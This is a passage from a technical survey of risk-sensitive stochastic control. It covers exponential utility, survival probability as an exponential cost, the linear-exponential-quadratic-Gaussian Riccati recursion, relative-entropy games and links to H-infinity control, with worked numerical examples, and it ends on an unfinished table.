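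Now suppose the owner has just paid 60 for an earlier repair. This multiplies both values by 3.3201, to 3.611 and 3.597, and careful running is still better.

*Risk-sensitive Semi-Markov Decision Problems with Discounted Cost and General Utilities* (2021) reaches the same factorisation by starting with a wide range of utility functions, which it handles by adding the accumulated cost to the state. For the exponential, the resulting value function splits into a factor that depends only on the accumulated cost and a factor that doesn't depend on it, so the optimal controls ignore the accumulated cost.

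### Risk aversion that ignores wealth

The standard objection to exponential utility is that people's attitude to risk depends on how much they have. Suppose a second owner has the same machine with two periods left but maximises the expected logarithm of final wealth. With 100 in the bank, careful running leaves 96 and fast running has a certainty equivalent of 96.2, so this owner runs the machine fast. With 70 in the bank, a breakdown would leave only 9. Careful running leaves 66 and fast running has a certainty equivalent of 65.3, so the owner runs the machine carefully. The owner with exponential utility runs it carefully in both cases, and would do so even with a million in the bank.

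Constant risk aversion has stranger consequences when the stakes are larger. At θ = 0.02, the exponential owner refuses a bet with even chances of losing 35 and winning any amount. The possible loss alone contributes ½ exp(0.7) = 1.007 to the expected exponential, while refusing the bet gives 1. A gain can at most reduce its own term to zero, so no prize can make the bet acceptable. Harvey suggests that a logarithmic function, under which risk aversion falls as wealth rises, may be more appropriate for simple models.

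The reply is that ignoring wealth is exactly what allows a recursion on the present state alone. Even a small departure from the exponential shows the price of giving this up. *Constant Exchange Risk Properties* weakens the assumption of constant risk aversion and obtains six utility functions, including the sum of two exponentials. For costs, such a controller might minimise E[exp(aC)] + E[exp(bC)] with b larger than a, both positive. After spending s, the objective for the remaining cost C′ is

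exp(as) E[exp(aC′)] + exp(bs) E[exp(bC′)].

The weight on the more cautious term grows with s, so this controller sensibly becomes more cautious as the money runs out. But because the past no longer factors out, the controller has to keep track of s.

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that there is no way around this for finite horizons without discounting. They ask which functions of the total reward's distribution a controller can optimise exactly, in every controlled Markov chain, by working backwards and choosing the best action in each state. They find that the ranking of distributions must have two properties:

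- Mixing two distributions with the same third one, in the same proportions, must not reverse their order. Otherwise the best action in one next state would depend on what happens in the others.
- Adding a fixed sum to both must not reverse their order. Otherwise the best action would depend on the reward so far.

The first property, together with continuity, implies expected utility. The second then leaves only the mean and the exponential. Any continuous objective for the total that has an exact recursion of this type must therefore satisfy Howard and Matheson's assumption. The result also rules out the weighted averages of exponential certainty equivalents, except when all the weight is on one value of γ.

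The theorem applies even to distributional reinforcement learning, in which algorithms store the whole distribution of future rewards for each state. Marthe and colleagues note that ordinary recursions can compute the variance and higher moments for a given policy but cannot optimise them. The probability of surviving to a fixed time is consistent with the theorem, because adding a "dead" state makes this probability the mean of a total reward.

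Financial mathematicians arrived at the exponential differently, by looking for ways to reassess a position's risk as information arrives so that today's assessment never conflicts with later ones. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) reports that the entropic risk with a constant parameter is the only convex measure with this time consistency that depends solely on the distribution of the final outcome and takes every possible loss into account. Convexity here means that diversification does not increase risk.

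*Dynamic risk measures* also considers letting the exponential's parameter change with time or circumstances, and finds that full time consistency holds when the parameter is constant. For example, a controller whose risk aversion is going to fall may reject a gamble today that it is certain to accept tomorrow.

*Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) restates Kupper and Schachermayer's uniqueness theorem, which assumes that the assessment depends only on the final outcome. The paper then lets the assessment also depend on how uncertainty resolves along the way. This allows many more time-consistent measures, because one can build them by applying a different one-period measure at each date. However, two plans with identical distributions of final wealth may then receive different values.

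### Optimal policies on continuous spaces

Howard and Matheson treated processes with finitely many states. In many applications, such as controlling the water level in a reservoir, the state and the action are continuous, and an optimal policy may not exist. For example, suppose an action u between 0 and 1 costs u, except that u = 0 costs 1. Then no action has the lowest cost, because u/2 costs less than u for every positive u. Even if each state has a best action, the rule that picks one could be so irregular that its expected cost is undefined.

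*More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* gives conditions under which optimal policies exist for a broad class of certainty equivalents. It converts the problem into an ordinary one by extending the state to record the accumulated cost. Chapman and Smith (2021) prove directly, in *Classical Risk-Averse Control for a Finite-Horizon Borel Model*, that exponential utility does not need this extension.

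Their conditions are fairly mild. The next state must depend continuously on the present state, the action and a random disturbance, and the distribution of the disturbance must vary continuously with the state and action. The set of actions must be compact, which for an interval means it is bounded and includes its endpoints. Costs must be bounded, and wherever the cost jumps, its value at that point must not exceed the values it approaches nearby. This excludes the example in which no action minimizes the cost.

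Chapman and Smith then work backwards from the horizon. If the cost-to-go at time t+1 is bounded and lower semicontinuous, it keeps both properties when they take its exponential, average over the disturbance, take the logarithm and add the present cost. A lower semicontinuous function on a compact set attains its minimum, and a known selection theorem supplies a measurable rule for choosing the minimising action, so that expectations are well defined. The cost-to-go at time t also has both properties, and the argument repeats down to time 0.

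The second half of the proof shows that no other policy does better. It factorises the exponential to take the present cost outside the expectation, and compares the recursion with the performance of an arbitrary policy, again one step at a time. There is therefore an optimal policy that uses only the present state and the time.

Chapman and Smith acknowledge that the recursion was already known, and it had already been used on such general spaces. *Continuous-time Markov decision processes with exponential utility* (2016) mentions an earlier treatment for bounded costs and mainly finite horizons. Chapman and Smith's contribution is a short, self-contained proof that avoids the extended state. Its main restriction is that costs must be bounded, which keeps the expected exponential finite. The theorem therefore does not cover the standard cost for linear systems, which grows with the square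 of the state on an unbounded space.

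## When an exponential cost is a survival probability

The survival problems of the 1950s and the exponential criterion of 1972 both lead to a multiplicative recursion because, when the cost is accumulated hazard, the survival probability is itself an expected exponential. But θ is then negative, so a controller who maximises the chance of survival is risk-seeking by the usual definition.

### From hazard to the exponential criterion

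A process survives a trajectory with accumulated hazard H with probability exp(−H). The trajectory is random, so the tower property gives

P(no catastrophe by time T) = E[exp(−H)].

The average covers the trajectories the process would follow if catastrophe never stopped it. An average over only the surviving trajectories would be too high, because they tend to have had low hazards.

With H as the cost and θ = −1, the exponential criterion becomes −log E[exp(−H)], so minimising it is the same as maximising survival. The recursion is

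V_t(x) = max over u of exp(−h(x, u)) Σ_y p(y | x, u) V_{t+1}(y), with V_T(x) = 1.

Nobody has to choose θ here, because hazard has a natural unit.

Physicists and probabilists know the identity as part of the Feynman–Kac formula. In continuous time, H is the integral of the hazard. *Potential theory, path integrals and the Laplacian of the indicator* (2013) derives the identity informally by cutting time into short slices, multiplying a particle's chances of surviving each slice, and averaging over all paths. *A perturbation theory for Feynman-Kac models and their particle interpretations* (2026) gives the example of a process whose death rate increases with its distance from a moving target. This hazard is quadratic, like the standard cost in linear control.

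### Forbidden sets as infinite hazard

A forbidden set B is the limiting case of a hazardous set as its hazard goes to infinity. If each period in B has hazard λ and the process spends N periods there, the survival probability is E[exp(−λN)]. As λ grows, exp(−λN) stays at 1 if N is 0 and otherwise falls to 0, so the survival probability approaches the probability of never entering B. If a process has a 90% chance of avoiding B and otherwise spends one period there, it survives with probability 0.937 when λ is 1, 0.901 when λ is 5, and 0.9 in the limit.

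*A Central Limit Theorem for Fleming-Viot Particle Systems with Soft Killing* (2016) distinguishes soft obstacles, which kill a particle at a finite rate while it is inside them, from hard obstacles, which kill it on contact and so have no finite killing rate.

In discrete time, however, we can avoid infinite hazards by assigning the danger to the state from which the process enters B. Let g(x, u) be the probability that the next state is safe. The hazard is then −log g(x, u), and the process moves among the safe states with probabilities p(y | x, u)/g(x, u). The factor g cancels in the recursion, so the survival probability is unchanged. *A Note on Random Walks with Absorbing barriers* (2016) uses this method for random walks, and Borkar's *A representation theorem for risk-sensitive value* (2019) uses it to write the survival probability of a controlled process as an exponential reward.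 In the wait-or-repair example, the hazards are 0.010 for a normal system, 0.051 for waiting with a strained one and 0.105 for repairing it.

### Why uneven danger is better for survival

A certain hazard of H = 1 gives a survival probability of exp(−1) = 0.368, while an even chance of H = 0 or H = 2 gives (1 + exp(−2))/2 = 0.568. A risk-averse controller who minimises E[exp(H)] prefers the certain hazard, because E[exp(H)] is 2.72 for the certain hazard and 4.19 for the gamble. Concentrating the danger in fewer outcomes widens the gap. The mean hazard is 1 in every row of this table.

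| Chance that the danger is present | Hazard if present | Survival, E[exp(−H)] | Risk-averse objective, E[exp(H)] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.368 | 2.72 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.568 | 4.19 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.900 | 2,204 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.990 | 2.7 × 10^41 |

Going down the table, survival improves while the risk-averse objective gets worse. Biswas and Borkar (2023) warn in *Ergodic Risk-Sensitive Control* that, in general, maximising an exponential reward is not equivalent to minimising an exponential cost with the sign of the reward flipped. With −h as the reward, maximising E[exp(−H)] is therefore a different problem from minimising E[exp(H)].

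To see that the pattern is general, let m be the mean of H. The curve exp(−H) lies above its tangent at m, so

exp(−H) ≥ exp(−m) [1 − (H − m)].

The average of the right-hand side is exp(−m). The probability of survival is therefore at least exp(−m), with equality only if H is the same in every outcome.

The hazard can be pictured as the rate at which potentially fatal blows arrive at random. The expected number of blows is then E[H], but only the first one matters. Suppose that a plant will run for ten years and that its design is equally likely to be sound, with no hazard, or flawed, with a hazard of 0.2 per year. A sound plant receives no blows and a flawed one receives two on average, so the expected number is 1. The plant's survival probability is 0.568. If a fresh coin toss decided each year whether the hazard was 0 or 0.2, fewer blows would land after the first, and the survival probability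 would fall to 0.387. With a hazard of exactly 0.1 every year, it would be 0.368.

This preference for shared danger depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Suppose two colonies each have an even chance of surviving. If a single event decides whether both survive or both die, the probability that both survive is ½, compared with ¼ if their fates are independent. But the probability that at least one survives is also ½ with the shared danger, compared with ¾ with independent dangers. The shared danger is therefore preferable if losing either colony would be a catastrophe, but not if only losing both would be.

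*Survival time of random walk in random environment among soft obstacles* (2008) considers another example, a walker that disappears with a fixed probability whenever it hits a randomly placed obstacle. Very long survival times occur because the walker tends to stay for a long time in regions without obstacles. These regions would not exist if the same obstacles were evenly spaced.

Maximising survival can therefore conflict with minimising the mean hazard. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) study controllers that survive a step with probability exp(−λc) if they violate a limit by c during that step. They prove that even with two states and two actions, the mean accumulated violation can grow without bound while the survival probability stays fixed. For example, a 15.8% chance of hazard 1 and a 10%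 chance of hazard 100 both give a survival probability of 0.9, but the mean hazards are 0.158 and 10. Milosevic and colleagues also show that the two objectives agree if the accumulated violation has an exponential distribution with mean τ, because the survival probability is then 1/(1 + λτ), which rises as τ falls.

### Small hazards

The criteria also agree approximately when H is small. For any H that is not negative,

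1 − H ≤ exp(−H) ≤ 1 − H + H²/2.

The probability of survival is therefore about 1 − E[H], with an error of at most E[H²]/2. E[exp(H)] is about 1 + E[H], so to a first approximation every controller minimises E[H].

Suppose the hazards in the original comparison are 100 times smaller. A certain hazard of 0.01 gives a survival probability of 0.99005, and an even chance of 0 or 0.02 gives 0.99010. The gamble is still better for survival, but reducing the certain hazard by half a percent would make the two probabilities about equal.

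A small mean is not enough for this approximation, because a rare trajectory may have a very large hazard. If there is a 1% chance of hazard 10 and the hazard is otherwise zero, the mean is 0.1 and the approximation gives a survival probability of 0.9, but the true figure is about 0.99. The horizon also matters, because a hazard of 0.01 per period adds up to 1 over 100 periods, and by then the criteria can differ widely.

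### Growing populations and random targets

With the opposite sign, the exponential cost is an expected population size. *Potential theory, path integrals and the Laplacian of the indicator* points out that a positive potential kills paths and a negative one creates them. If a population starts with one member and is multiplied by exp(c) each period, its expected size is E[exp(C)], where C is the sum of the growth rates c along a trajectory. A guaranteed growth rate of 1 gives an expected size of 2.72, while an even chance of 0 or 2 gives 4.19. A risk-averse controller thus behaves like someone trying to keep down the expected number of pests, who worries most about the few trajectories on which they multiply fastest.

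Expected size is a poor guide to whether a population will survive. *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a plant population that grows by 30% in a good year and shrinks by 25% in a bad one, with equal probability. The mean yearly factor is 1.025, so after 100 years the expected population is about 12 times its initial size. But the median is 0.28 times the initial size, since a good year and a bad year together multiply the population by 0.975. In the long run the population almost certainly dies out, and the mean keeps growing only because of a few very lucky histories.

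Exponential utility for rewards has another interpretation. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, observe that a utility function that rises from 0 to 1 has the same form as a cumulative distribution function. One can therefore interpret U(x) as the probability that a random target T is at most x. If T is independent of the reward R, then

E[U(R)] = P(R ≥ T).

For rewards that cannot be negative, the risk-averse utility 1 − exp(−γR) is the probability that R reaches an exponentially distributed target with mean 1/γ. At γ = 0.001 the mean target is 1,000, and the ticket that pays 1,000 with probability 0.05 reaches the target with probability 0.05 × (1 − exp(−1)) = 0.0316. A sure payment of 32 has almost the same chance, so the ticket's certainty equivalent is about 32.

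The exponential target also explains the delta property. Suppose we add a sure amount Δ to every prize. If Δ alone reaches the target, the choice of gamble makes no difference. If it does not, the remaining part of the target has the same exponential distribution as the original, so the ranking of the gambles stays the same.

In this interpretation, a person is averse to risk because low targets are more likely than high ones. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, show that any target with a decreasing probability density gives a concave, and hence risk-averse, utility function. They stress that the target must be independent of the outcome. For example, an investor may need a higher nominal return when inflation is high. If inflation also affects the investments' returns, a utility function of the return alone may not represent the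 investor's aim.

One can model a catastrophe as striking when H reaches a random threshold, exponentially distributed with mean 1, just as a target-seeker succeeds when γR reaches such a threshold. In both cases, events after the first make no difference. A target-seeker, who wants at least one event, should therefore avoid concentrating the chances of the event in a few outcomes, while a survivor, who wants none, should prefer to concentrate them.

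### Discounting as mortality

Suppose now that the hazard has the same value δ in every state and under every action, and let β = exp(−δ). The probability of surviving t periods is β^t whatever the controller does. If rewards count only while the controller is alive, the expected lifetime reward is

E[r_0] + β E[r_1] + β² E[r_2] + …

A controller who survives each period with probability β and values all periods of life equally makes the same choices as an immortal one who discounts the future by a factor of β per period. With β = 0.99, the mortal controller has a 1% chance of dying each period and collects rewards for 100 periods on average.

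*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) notes that only a constant hazard gives a memoryless survival function, meaning that having survived so far does not change the odds of surviving any given further time. This fails if the hazard is constant but unknown. If it is equally likely to be 0 or 0.02 per period, the probability of surviving 100 periods is 0.568, compared with 0.368 for a known hazard of 0.01. Anyone alive by then can be 88% confident that the hazard is 0, and so should discount the future much less than at the start.

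If the hazard depends on the state and action, and a reward counts only if the controller survives the period in which it is earned, the recursion becomes

V(x) = max over u of exp(−h(x, u)) [ r(x, u) + β Σ_y p(y | x, u) V(y) ].

As in the gold-mining problem, the survival factor multiplies both the present reward and the future. Milosevic and colleagues show that, with their normalisation, adding a constant κ to every reward adds κ times the probability of surviving to a random horizon to the objective, which encourages the controller to stay alive. In ordinary discounting over an infinite horizon, the same constant would not affect the choice of policy. The level of the rewards therefore matters when the controller can influence its chance of death, and if every reward is negative, the best policy may be to die as soon as possible.

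### Is a survival objective reckless?

*Risk Sensitive Path Integral Control* (2012) notes that large variations in cost are favourable when θ is negative. For survival, the gamble between hazards 0 and 2 is better than a certain hazard of 1 simply because it gives a 57% chance of living instead of 37%, so choosing it doesn't imply a taste for gambling.

The amount of hazard risk even depends on how one describes the problem. A 1% chance of entering a forbidden state in the next period can be described as a 1% chance of infinite hazard or as a hazard of 0.01005 with certainty. The survival probability is 0.99 either way, but E[exp(H)] is infinite under the first description and 1.0101 under the second. A controller averse to hazard risk can therefore treat the same danger differently depending on the description.

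The same issue arises in control as inference, a method that treats choosing actions as a statistical estimation problem. It introduces a fictitious "optimality" event at each step, which occurs with probability exp(−c) for a cost c. The probability that all the events occur on a given trajectory is exp(−C), where C is the total cost. *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) notes that the resulting recursion resembles risk-seeking control, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this optimism an artifact of exact inference. That criticism is fair if the goal is a low mean cost, but in a survival problem the events are real and the objective is the probability that they all occur.

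A survival maximiser takes large gambles when the alternative is bad enough. A 50% chance of immediate death and a 50% chance of complete safety is equivalent to a certain hazard of log 2, or about 0.69, and is preferable to any larger one. Bold play in a casino is reasonable for the same reason.

Maximising rewards can also lead to recklessness. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) analyses reward maximisers that cease to operate when their resources run out. They have limited liability, because they can't lose more than they have. Suppose such an agent has 10 units and one round left. It can gain 1 for certain, or take an even chance of gaining or losing 100. The bet would average zero if the agent bore the full loss, but it can lose only 10, so its average gain is 45. A survival maximiser would take the certain gain.

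A better objection is that the survival maximiser cares only about survival. It is indifferent between a free plan and one that costs a million if both give the same chance of survival, and it would choose the costly plan if that plan raised the chance by one in a billion. It also ignores any uncertainty about the million, so its risk preference does not apply to costs that leave survival unaffected. One remedy, which Borkar discusses, is to maximise the expected reward subject to a minimum probability of survival.

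The preference for uneven danger also depends on reasonable estimates of the odds. The survival maximiser prefers an untested option with hazard 0 or 2 to a familiar one with hazard 1, but this is the right choice only if the probability of hazard 2 is below about 73%. If the model is in doubt, protection against errors in the odds may therefore be useful. The risk-averse sign provides it by treating nature as an opponent rather than a helper.

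## Linear systems and worst-case disturbances, 1973 to the 1990s

Engineers often describe a system near its target with linear equations and a penalty that grows with the square of the deviation. An autopilot, for example, is penalized for being off course and for moving the rudder, and doubling the error quadruples its penalty. Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, put such a penalty into the exponential criterion and found that the best controller is still linear and is the same one that would be used against an intelligent opponent.

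### Jacobson's problem and its Riccati equation

In discrete time the state x is a list of numbers that follows

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t,

where the disturbances w_t are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and covariance matrix N. The total cost is C = ½ Σ (xᵀMx + uᵀRu), and the controller minimises (1/θ) log E[exp(θC)].

For θ near 0 this is the ordinary linear-quadratic problem. Its cost-to-go has the form ½xᵀPx plus a constant, and the matrix P follows a backward recursion called the Riccati equation. The noise adds to the constant but doesn't change P or the controller. Control theorists call this property certainty equivalence, and QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence* credits it to Simon (1956) and Theil (1957).

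To see what the exponential changes, take a single number x with x′ = x + u + w and cost ½(x² + u²) per period. Suppose that the cost-to-go from the next state is ½Px′² plus a constant, and write y for x + u. The recursion needs the certainty equivalent of ½P(y + w)², which depends on the integral over w of

exp( θP(y + w)²/2 − w²/(2N) ).

The exponent is quadratic in w, and the coefficient of w² is −½(1/N − θP). If 1/N is larger than θP, completing the square gives

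certainty equivalent = ½P̃y² − (1/(2θ)) log(1 − θNP), with P̃ = P/(1 − θNP) = (P⁻¹ − θN)⁻¹.

The controller then minimises ½[x² + u² + P̃(x + u)²] in the ordinary way, which gives u = −[P̃/(1 + P̃)] x, and the new P is 1 + P̃/(1 + P̃). A risk-averse controller therefore acts as if the future cost coefficient were P̃ instead of the smaller P.

The same substitution works for matrices. Shaiju and Petersen, in *Formulas for Discrete Time LQR, LQG, LEQG and Minimax LQG Optimal Control*, set out the ordinary and risk-sensitive formulas side by side. (LEQG stands for linear exponential quadratic Gaussian, the usual name for Jacobson's problem.) Without cross terms between state and action, the recursion is

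P_t = M + Aᵀ (P_{t+1}⁻¹ + BR⁻¹Bᵀ − θN)⁻¹ A.

The term BR⁻¹Bᵀ measures how far the controller can move the state for a given control penalty. The noise term has the opposite sign, so it cancels part of the control term when θ is positive. Duncan and Pasik-Duncan point out in *Some Results on Optimal Control for a Partially Observed Linear Stochastic System* that the continuous-time equation also differs from the ordinary one by a single extra term.

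Over a long horizon, the scalar P converges to a constant. With unit noise, this constant satisfies P² − P = 1/(1 − θ), and the controller applies u = −kx with gain k = P − 1.

| θ | Gain k | Variance of the state | Mean cost per period | Exponential criterion per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.366 | 1.67 | 0.948 | 0.431 |
| 0 | 0.618 | 1.17 | 0.809 | 0.809 |
| 0.2 | 0.725 | 1.08 | 0.825 | 1.058 |
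| 0.4 | 0.884 | 1.01 | 0.903 | 1.752 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | infinite |

A risk-averse controller thus corrects deviations more forcefully. At θ = 0.2 this raises the mean cost by only 2%. *Pessimistic Optimal Choice for Risk-averse Agents* (Vitale, 2013) finds the same pattern in economic models that also discount the future. A risk-averse central bank changes interest rates more aggressively, which makes inflation less volatile, and a risk-averse monopolist produces more in order to make its profits less variable.

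The row for θ = −1 can be read as a survival problem. Suppose the hazard in each period is ½(x² + u²), so that both straying from the target and correcting hard are dangerous. The controller with gain 0.366 then maximises the chance of survival. In the long run, its probability of surviving each further period is exp(−0.431), or 0.650, compared with 0.636 for the ordinary controller, which minimises the mean hazard.

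### Breakdown

The step above requires θNP to be below 1. If it isn't, the exponential of the cost grows at least as fast as the Gaussian density shrinks, and the integral is infinite.

With unit noise the limit is θ = 0.5. The gain at that value is 1, so the controller cancels the whole deviation each period and only the latest disturbance remains. The cost of a period is then w², and the expectation of exp(0.5w²) is infinite because the density of w falls as exp(−0.5w²). A controller with a fixed horizon can do slightly better by varying the gain. At θ = 0.5 the optimal criterion is finite for every finite horizon, but its value per period grows without bound as the horizon lengthens. At θ = 0.51 the optimal criterion is finite for up to four periods and infinite for five or more.

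The criterion can't rank policies once they all have infinite cost. Vitale interprets this as an agent so pessimistic that it considers its own control useless. But the system can still be controlled at θ = 0.51, where a gain of 1 keeps the state near zero with a mean cost of 1 per period. The criterion fails because the cost and the noise are both unbounded and θ is large.

In the scalar problem the gain depends only on the product θN, so the noise matters as much as one's attitude to risk when choosing θ. A controller with θ = 0.2 works when the noise variance is 1, but breaks down if the variance reaches 2.5.

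Choosing θ just below the limit is also unwise. At θ = 0.49, with x + u near 0, about a third of the integral comes from disturbances larger than 6 in size, which under the model occur roughly twice in a billion periods. Few people would trust a Gaussian model, or a quadratic cost, for disturbances that large.

### Relative entropy and the imaginary opponent

Jacobson's opponent comes from a general formula that needs neither linearity nor Gaussian noise. Let P₀ be the controller's model, that is, the probability distribution of trajectories under a given policy, and let Q be any other distribution. The relative entropy of Q from P₀ is

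KL(Q‖P₀) = E_Q[log(dQ/dP₀)],

where dQ/dP₀ is the ratio of the two probabilities of a trajectory. It is infinite if Q allows something that P₀ rules out. For θ above 0,

(1/θ) log E[exp(θC)] = sup over Q of [ E_Q[C] − (1/θ) KL(Q‖P₀) ].

The supremum matters. Some lecture notes print an infimum for positive θ, which is wrong.

Petersen (2006), in *Minimax LQG Control*, gives a short proof for bounded costs. Let Q* be the distribution that multiplies the probability of each trajectory by exp(θC) and then rescales so that the total is 1. By definition,

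log(dQ*/dP₀) = θC − log E[exp(θC)].

Now split log(dQ/dP₀) into log(dQ/dQ*) plus log(dQ*/dP₀), and average under Q. This gives

KL(Q‖P₀) = KL(Q‖Q*) + θE_Q[C] − log E[exp(θC)],

and rearranging,

E_Q[C] − (1/θ) KL(Q‖P₀) = (1/θ) log E[exp(θC)] − (1/θ) KL(Q‖Q*).

Relative entropy is never negative, because s log s ≥ s − 1 for every s ≥ 0, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The left-hand side is therefore at most the exponential criterion, and the two are equal when Q = Q*.

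One can read the formula as a game in which an opponent distorts the model to raise the expected cost, but incurs a penalty of 1/θ for each unit of relative entropy. When θ is small, the penalty is large and the opponent distorts the model only a little. For the 1% chance of losing 10,000, an opponent facing θ = 0.0001 raises the probability of the loss to 2.7%. The expected loss under the distorted odds is 267, the penalty is 97, and the difference is the criterion's value of 170. At θ = 0.001 the opponent raises the probability to 99.6%, which is why that controller values the gamble at more than half of the full loss.

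In the linear problem the opponent distorts the noise. Petersen shows that shifting the mean of a Gaussian by v, without changing its variance, costs v²/2 in relative entropy when the variance is 1, which becomes v²/(2N) for variance N. An opponent restricted to such shifts solves

max over v of [ ½P(y + v)² − v²/(2θN) ] = ½P̃y²,

with the same P̃ as before. Jacobson's game, in which the disturbance is a deliberate move and not a random one, therefore leads to the same controller. An opponent who can choose any distribution also makes the noise more variable, but this only changes the constant. At θ = 0.2 the opponent pushes the state away from zero by 0.145x in each period and raises the noise variance from 1 to 1.53. Breakdown occurs when distortion is so cheap that the opponent can gain without limit.

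Unlike planning for the worst conceivable outcome, this game penalizes disturbances. Fleming (2006), in *Risk Sensitive Stochastic Control and Differential Games*, calls the plain worst-case approach "ultraconservative" because it treats all disturbances as equally likely, and describes how penalizing unlikely ones makes it less conservative. Fleming also shows that the game is the limit of the risk-sensitive problem as the noise vanishes and θ grows in proportion.

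For θ below 0 the last term of the proof changes sign, so the supremum becomes an infimum:

(1/θ) log E[exp(θC)] = inf over Q of [ E_Q[C] + (1/|θ|) KL(Q‖P₀) ].

The opponent is now a helper who incurs a penalty for lowering the cost, so Jacobson's game becomes cooperative. For survival, with θ = −1 and C the accumulated hazard H, the helper's Q* reweights the probability of each trajectory by exp(−H), which gives the distribution of trajectories conditional on survival. If H is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the probability that a survivor faced a hazard of 2 is 0.12. The mean hazard among survivors is 0.24 and the relative entropy is 0.33. They add up to 0.57, which is minus the logarithm of the survival probability.

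### Noisy measurements

So far the controller has measured the state exactly. The cost s already incurred therefore dropped out of the multiplicative recursion, since exp(θs) was a known factor. With noisy measurements, s is unknown, and estimates of s are linked to estimates of the present state, because a system that is far from its target now has probably been incurring high costs for some time.

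In *Optimization of stochastic linear systems with additive measurement and process noise* (1974), Speyer, Deyst and Jacobson found that the optimal action generally depends on estimates of all past and present states, so the number of estimates needed grows over time. If only the final state is penalized, the estimate of the current state is enough.

*Optimal control of partially observable stochastic systems with an exponential-of-integral performance index* (Bensoussan and van Schuppen, 1983; journal version 1985) gives a solution of fixed size to the general problem in continuous time. Researchers had long thought that no such solution existed. The controller needs only a vector as long as the state. The equation for this vector has the same structure as the Kalman filter, the standard method for updating an estimate of a linear system from noisy data, but it also contains the cost function.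 An engineer therefore can't design the estimator before deciding how heavily to penalize each error.

Shaiju and Petersen derive the discrete-time version in *A Formula for the Optimal Cost in the General Discrete-Time LEQG Problem*. They weight each possible present state by its probability given the measurements, multiplied by the average of exp(θs) over the histories that lead to it. These weights keep the shape of a Gaussian curve, so the controller has to track only the curve's centre, spread and height.

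In a survival problem, the cost-dependent filter is statistically correct. The factor exp(−s) is the probability of having survived a past hazard s, so the filter counts survival as one more observation. In the same way, long survival was evidence of a low hazard when the hazard was constant but unknown.

Whittle (1981), in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*, recovered a modified form of certainty equivalence. (Whittle's θ has the opposite sign, so that −θ measures risk aversion.) The controller can still pick a single value for the unknown state and act as if it were true, but for a risk-averse controller this value is a pessimistic one. In the scalar case, let x̂ be the filter's estimate and S its error variance. The controller chooses the x that maximises

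½Px² − (x − x̂)²/(2θS).

The first term is the future cost from x, and the second is a penalty for departing from the evidence. The maximum is at x̂/(1 − θSP), and the controller multiplies this value by the gain it would use with perfect information. For example, with θ = 0.2, S = 0.5 and an estimate of 10, the controller acts as if the state were 12.1 and applies a correction of 8.8. If the state were known to be 10, it would apply 7.2. The ordinary controller applies 6.2 in either case.

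With noisy measurements, the problem can also break down in a new way. If θSP reaches 1, the maximum doesn't exist, even if the control and filtering equations each have a solution. With several state variables, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix product SP must be below 1/θ.

### The link to H-infinity control

During the 1980s another group of engineers was designing controllers without using probabilities. In H-infinity control, the designer wants the total of x² + u² to be at most γ² times the total of the squared disturbances, whatever the disturbances are. Glover and Doyle (1988), in *Relations between H∞ and risk sensitive controllers*, showed that the steady-state risk-sensitive controller is the one that maximises a certain entropy integral among all controllers that satisfy such a bound.

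In the game, the opponent who shifts the noise can't achieve a net gain starting from x = 0, so the total of x² + u² is at most 1/θ times the total of v² when N = 1. The risk-sensitive controller therefore meets the H-infinity bound with γ² = 1/θ. The risk-sensitive and H-infinity Riccati equations coincide. *Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Optimal Control on Positive Cones* (2026) notes this for a cost without the factor ½, where the relation becomes 1/γ² = 2θ. With noisy measurements, *State-space solutions to standard H2 and H∞ control problems* requires solutions to two Riccati equations and requires the largest eigenvalue of their product to be below γ², which matches the condition for the risk-sensitive problem.

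One can check the bound by hand in the scalar example. A constant disturbance v moves the state until the correction balances it, at x = v/k and u = −v. The ratio of x² + u² to v² is then 1 + 1/k², and for gains k up to 1 no other disturbance gives a larger ratio.

| θ | Guaranteed ratio, 1/θ | Actual worst ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 3.62 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 2.90 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.28 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

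The equations thus break down at the limit of the protection that any controller can offer. In this example, they fail when the controller is required to keep the ratio below 2, which no controller can do.

The same approach works without linear equations. Baras and James (1997), in *Robust and Risk-Sensitive Output Feedback Control for Finite State Machines*, assign a magnitude to each possible departure from a machine's normal behaviour and look for a controller whose cost stays below a fixed multiple of the total magnitude. They obtain the solution from a risk-sensitive problem with very small noise. For the linear case, *Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Covariance Steering* (2026) aims to control the spread of the state as well as the cost, and proves that a unique solution exists when θ is close to 0.

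### What the guarantee covers

The relative entropy formula holds for every Q, including the true distribution of trajectories. For any θ above 0, therefore,

true mean cost ≤ (1/θ) log E[exp(θC)] + (1/θ) KL(truth‖model).

By minimising the exponential criterion, a controller minimises the part of this bound that it can compute. *Robustness and risk-sensitive filtering* (Boel, James and Petersen) proves a bound of the same form for estimation errors. *Robust Properties of Risk-Sensitive Control* (Dupuis, James and Petersen, 2000) uses the exponential criterion to bound a system's average output power in terms of its input power.

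The bound also suggests a way to choose θ. Petersen fixes the amount of relative entropy the controller should tolerate and picks the θ that minimizes the worst-case mean cost. In the scalar example, a tolerance of 0.05 per period gives a θ of about 0.18 and a worst-case mean cost of about 1.30 per period. A tolerance of 0.5 gives a θ of about 0.34 and a cost of about 2.90.

To see the benefit, suppose the controllers are designed for x′ = x + u + w but the true system is x′ = ax + u + w. The table gives the true mean cost per period.

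| Controller designed with | a = 0.7 | a = 1 | a = 1.3 | a = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 1.29 | 19.3 |
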